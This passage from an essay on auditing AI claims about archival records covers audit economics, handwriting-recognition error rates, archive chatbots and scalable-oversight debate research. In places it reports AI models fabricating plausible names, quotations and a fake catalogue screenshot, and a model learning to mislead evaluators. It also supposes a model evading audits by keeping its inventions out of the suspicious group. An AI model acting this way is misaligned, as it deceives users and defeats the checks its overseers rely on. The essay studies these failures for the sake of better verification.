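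None of the three designs would deter invention. Even if each of the 10,000 claims had the same 1% chance of being audited, and audits exposed half of the inventions they examined, the penalty would have to be more than 199 times the gain. In the 50–50 design, a model that kept its inventions out of the suspicious group would have about one in 180 of them audited.

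## Can machines or better evidence make checking cheaper?

If audits cost less, the same budget would cover more claims. A checker has to trace the reference, get to the record, find the page, read it and decide what it proves, and technology has cut the cost of some of these steps more than others. Machines can now read some handwriting for about a cent a page. Tracing is easier when published work leads to the record, as when GPT-6.2 Astra followed a thesis footnote to Chabot's diary. But somebody still has to take the paper out of its box and photograph it, and deciding what it proves often takes someone who knows the period.

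### How well do machines read handwriting?

Researchers score a machine's transcript by comparing it with a careful human one. The character error rate is the number of characters an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the machine's version into the human one, divided by the number of characters in the human version. The word error rate is the same measure for words, and it is usually higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

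Some of the best results are for English. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), Humphries reports that he and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words in all. It got 4.4% of the words wrong, or 1.3% excluding errors in punctuation, capital letters and formatting. An earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had missed 11% of words in a test on similar material, according to American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?*.

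Older scripts are harder to transcribe. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found no off-the-shelf model that could usefully transcribe medieval court records, so the researchers trained their own and had Gemini 3 Pro correct its output. *ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medieval Arabic treatises on astronomy and mathematics. Typed pages are easier, even on poor microfilm like the files of Uruguay's military dictatorship used in *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026). *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) gives a result for one typed letter in a Russian archive.

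| Documents | Reader | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 18th–19th century | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| The same documents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| The same documents | An OpenAI model | 16.8% | 23.5% |
| English handwriting in general | Transkribus, a specialist tool, without extra training | 8% | 20% |
| Medieval English court records | Specially trained model, corrected by Gemini 3 Pro | Not available | 12% |
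| Medieval Arabic science | Gemini 3 Flash | 16–22% | 54–64% |
| Uruguayan typescript, median page | Qwen 3.6 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Russian typed letter, 1905 | Machine transcript | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers ignored different kinds of trivial difference. The Uruguayan figures also don't reflect some bad failures. On average, Qwen got 11.2% of characters wrong, far more than on the median page, because it did very badly on a few pages. Models sometimes skipped large blocks of text or got stuck repeating themselves.

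Two experts who independently transcribed the same Arabic pages differed on only 2.6% of characters, so illegible pages don't explain Gemini's much higher error rate. Two specialist models, one for historical documents and one for Arabic, did far worse, getting at least 59% of characters wrong. In one line, a scribe had drawn out a pen stroke to lengthen a word, and Gemini produced 4,037 characters instead of 11.

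El Jamiy and colleagues favored manuscripts that aren't online, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. A model can appear to read a text that it is reproducing from its training data. Minturn (2026), in *Gamechanger*, describes an informal test at the University of Virginia in which ChatGPT seemed to transcribe the opening of the Koran correctly. The librarian watching wondered how much of the text the model was reading and how much came from its training.

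The accuracy a checker needs depends on the task. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) found that one scholarly task with Greek papyri still works when 20% of characters are wrong, while another needs an error rate of 3%. A search for files about the clerk's ministry can work despite many wrong letters, but one wrong digit could spoil a check of the date on his memo.

### Errors that look right

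When older software misreads a page, it often produces obvious nonsense, while language models are more likely to produce a sensible word. In the Uruguayan files, Gardella and colleagues found that models swapped the names of people and countries for others, mostly where the page was clearly legible. Models also added people to lists of names and invented words for unreadable passages, despite instructions to mark these as illegible. Human rights investigators use this archive, so an extra name could do real harm.

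Such mistakes barely raise the character error rate. If a model changes four letters of a surname on a 2,000-character page, the rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the transcript now names the wrong person.

*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often misreadings of 500 handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese or English, were plausible. A separate language model estimated whether each misreading or the correct text was more probable. It rated the misreading more probable for 63–91% of errors by the tested models, depending on the model, and for 49% of errors by people. A misreading can pass this test by chance, so the gap between models and people is more informative than the percentages themselves.

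Models can ignore what is on the page, even in printed text. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in Greek and Arabic editions, and all five models they tested strayed further from the altered text than traditional software did. In an extreme example from *CHURRO* (2025), a model couldn't read an 18th-century Dutch letter and produced text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

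Humphries found no invented passages in his English documents, so the problem depends heavily on the model and the material. The Uruguayan archive's privacy rules limited that study to models the researchers could run on their own computers, and those models may be weaker than Gemini. But HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* reports that Gemini 3 also invented plausible passages when it could no longer follow the text of 1940s Chinese newspapers.

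Some archives may prefer a worse transcript for this reason. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, describe a chatbot for a civil rights collection at the University of South Carolina. The collection's transcripts came from 2018 software that handled handwriting badly. In pilot tests, newer models were more fluent but less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. The team kept the old transcripts and cleaned them up, because it would rather lose information than invent it.

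Comparing several models' transcripts catches many of the remaining errors. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), Humphries compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcript of the English documents with versions by two other models. The other versions differed from Gemini's in 374 places, about 4% of the text. Checking those places revealed 106 of Gemini's 139 errors, not counting punctuation and capital letters. At five seconds per place, the checking would take about 37 seconds a page, compared with 141 seconds for a Bentham transcript.

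All three models made the other 33 errors, such as correcting "Mooss" to "Moose", much as the volunteers who copied |Xam notebooks seem to have shared misreadings. A fourth model would have caught 15 of these errors but roughly doubled the number of words to review. The method also depends on products that can change at short notice. Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, and its successor got 5.6% of words wrong on the same documents, compared with 4.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

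### Photographing costs more than reading

At Gemini 3's launch prices, transcribing a page took about 1,700 input tokens at $2 per million and 500 output tokens at $12 per million, or about one cent. Transcribe Bentham spent about £1.92 a page on digitization, more than 200 times as much. Machine transcription of the 500 million pages the US National Archives has online would cost around $5 million, but photographing the other 13 billion at Bentham's rate would cost about £25 billion. A project that large might well pay less per page, but photographing the pages would still cost far more than transcribing them.

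Digitization can also make records temporarily harder to check. In January 2026, the ICRC began withdrawing series from its general archives for a digitization program that runs through 2027. The program covers tens of millions of records, including 36 million index cards about prisoners of war and civilian internees in the Second World War. An outside company scans the general archives away from the ICRC's Geneva premises, so readers can't consult them in the meantime.

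The ICRC's *Digitization of archives* lists 27 series, or parts of series, due back between January and May 2027. Only one has a copy on microfilm or microfiche. If a chatbot makes a claim about the ICRC's series on the Spanish Civil War, a reader will probably have to wait until at least April 2027 to check it against the originals.

The scans may not go online as soon as the boxes return. The ICRC expects to open a new platform by the end of 2027, but in its guidance for readers it promises online access only "within a few years". Meanwhile, it accepts requests about people held in the Second World War only once a year. Its library is putting close to 9,000 publications online in 2026 and 2027. Once the archive's scans are online, readers should be able to check many of the references chatbots give them without writing to an archivist.

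### Asking the archive's own chatbot

An AI assistant can help a checker search records that are already online. Most archival assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software selects documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* discusses assistants at the European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library, and a pilot at the US National Archives.

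The Parliament's assistant, Archibot, bases each answer on at most ten documents. It chooses them from 75,000 quality-checked files, 5% of a total of about 1.5 million. If it finds no mention of a decision, the decision may still be recorded in the other 95%, which it doesn't search.

Archibot is useful as a search tool because its answers cite specific documents that a checker can read, although Finn and Khosrowi warn that such assistants can cite sources inaccurately. They also criticize how archives present these assistants. The Parliament invites people to "Ask the EP Archives", and the American pilot called itself an "Expert Archivist" in a demonstration, to the dismay of some archival staff. People may come to treat a summary of a few documents as a complete history. The worry is reasonable, but the article is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

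Aydin and colleagues tested versions of their chatbot, Lighthouse, on 50 factual questions. One version looked up prepared answers with citations. Another used a language model trained on the archive's transcripts and answered without citing sources. A hybrid combined prepared answers with a general language model. The version that used only prepared answers scored best, and the hybrid came second.

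But the team had built the winning version from the same set of questions, so its success mostly shows that an answer key works for questions somebody has already answered. The scores also measured how closely an answer's wording matched a short reference answer, which penalized longer answers even if they were correct. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant would handle a new question about the archive.

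### What evidence could the claimant supply?

A checker can also ask whoever makes a claim to support it, as Wiki Education does when it asks for the paragraph behind each sentence. UVA Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires that the output of AI used to find or describe records be traceable to specific source items. For an undigitized record, the claimant might supply a shelf mark, a picture of the page, an exact quotation or the name of someone who has seen the record.

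A shelf mark, the code that staff use to fetch an item, is useful mainly because it makes a false claim much easier to refute. The checker can order a single file instead of searching 40 boxes. If the letter isn't there, the claim is wrong as stated, unless the archive has misfiled or renumbered the letter. A shelf mark doesn't prove much by itself, though. Gemini gave four references for Francis Beaton's will, and all of them existed but belonged to other men's wills.

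A picture of the page lets anyone who can read the handwriting confirm the words. It doesn't prove that the document is genuine or its contents true, and the photographer may have cropped out a date or the next sentence. Gemini has already produced a fake catalogue screenshot, so the checker should get the picture from the archive or ask the archive to confirm it. Archives could make this easier by digitally signing their scans, which would show that nobody had altered them since.

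An exact quotation is useful if the checker has the text, because a program can search for the words in seconds. Without the text, a quotation is weak evidence because it may be invented, as ChatGPT's lines from Setsuko's diary were.

Errors in machine transcripts make the comparison harder. Suppose 4.4% of the words in a transcript are wrong and the errors are independent. A genuine 20-word quotation then has only about a 40% chance of matching the transcript exactly (0.956²⁰). With 12% of the words wrong, as in the medieval court records, the chance is about 8%. A program can allow for small differences, but it will then also accept some false quotations, and it could miss a change as small as the zero that somebody added to the Dresden death toll.

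An accurate quotation can also mislead. The note of Himmler's telephone call contains an instruction not to kill one trainload of Jews, but Irving applied it to all Jews.

A named witness can answer questions about the record and has a reputation to lose. When a journalist doubted Bellesiles's San Francisco records, a reference librarian could explain that the official ones had burned. But even an honest witness can misread a page, and a claimant can invent witnesses, as Zhemao did when she used other accounts to vouch for her work. Contacting the witness through the archive is safer than using an address the claimant supplied. Some archives also sell certified copies, so that the archive itself vouches for the text.

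Confirmation has to come from a source the claimant doesn't control, whatever evidence the checker asks for. If raters rewarded a model simply for attaching shelf marks and pictures, training would encourage it to produce convincing ones, whether or not they were real.

### Can two models check each other?

In AI safety research, debate is a method in which two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that each model will point out the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to settle a few specific points.

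Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with human debaters who could read a short story. The judge could read only their arguments and the passages they quoted, and software confirmed that each quotation was in the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

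Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate each other in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model became better at misleading people after training, but it had no opponent to point out its mistakes.

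Later results suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than a single adviser on every task they tried. Debate also worked better than having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but this second comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had all the information but less skill.

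A rater who can't read the 1931 memo is in a similar position to these judges, except that in the story experiments the debaters and the software that checked their quotations had the full text. If nobody can confirm quotations from the memo, a dishonest debater can invent one, and an honest opponent can only deny that it is real. The judge then has no good way to choose between them. If neither model has seen the memo, the debate only shows which answer sounds more convincing.

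Debate could be more useful once somebody has photographed the record. Suppose one model quoted the instruction in Himmler's note as evidence of a general order. The words would pass a quotation check, but an opponent with the same page could quote the part about a transport from Berlin. The judge would see the problem without reading the whole file. Showing the judge a photograph of each quoted line would be safer than showing a machine transcript, since both debaters might rely on the same transcription error.

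### Closed, uncatalogued, lost and disputed records

Cheaper scanning wouldn't open every record. The ICRC's files from 1976 to 1985 stay closed until 2035. The Uruguayan archive has more than three million pages, but the public dataset that Gardella and colleagues used has only 175 page images, which reviewers selected to exclude sensitive personal information. Copyright keeps other scans offline, including some at Library and Archives Canada. An archivist may be able to confirm a quotation without releasing the page, but that takes staff time, and other people must trust the archivist.

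Software can help describe an uncatalogued box after somebody has scanned it, but the archive first has to decide that the box is worth scanning. When choosing what to scan, the ICRC considered how fragile a series was, how often readers used it and whether it had a finding aid. Criteria like these probably make many undescribed records a low priority for scanning.

If a record is destroyed before anyone copies it, later technology usually can't bring it back. In 2024 and 2025, the International Council on Archives gave online training to more than 60 archivists from 30 Ukrainian institutions as part of an emergency digitization project. Scanning also carries a small risk, because the originals may have to travel. The ICRC avoids sending series on similar subjects at the same time, so that a single accident wouldn't destroy too much of the evidence on one subject.

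Experts can also disagree about what a document shows even when they agree on what it contains. Aydin and colleagues write that "ground truth" is a foreign concept to professional historians, who expect several perspectives on the same events to be valid. While preparing answers for Lighthouse, the team asked three history graduate students whether the newspaper publisher John McCray had needed to organize the Progressive Democratic Party, which he co-founded in 1944 to increase Black political participation in South Carolina. One answered "Yes" and another "Not necessary, but effective".

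A history scholar combined the replies into a short answer that called the party essential and left out the disagreement. Another expert gave that answer three out of five for accuracy and the longer version five. Raters could confirm from a single reliable record when McCray founded the party, but even after reading his entire archive, they could still disagree about whether he had to found it.
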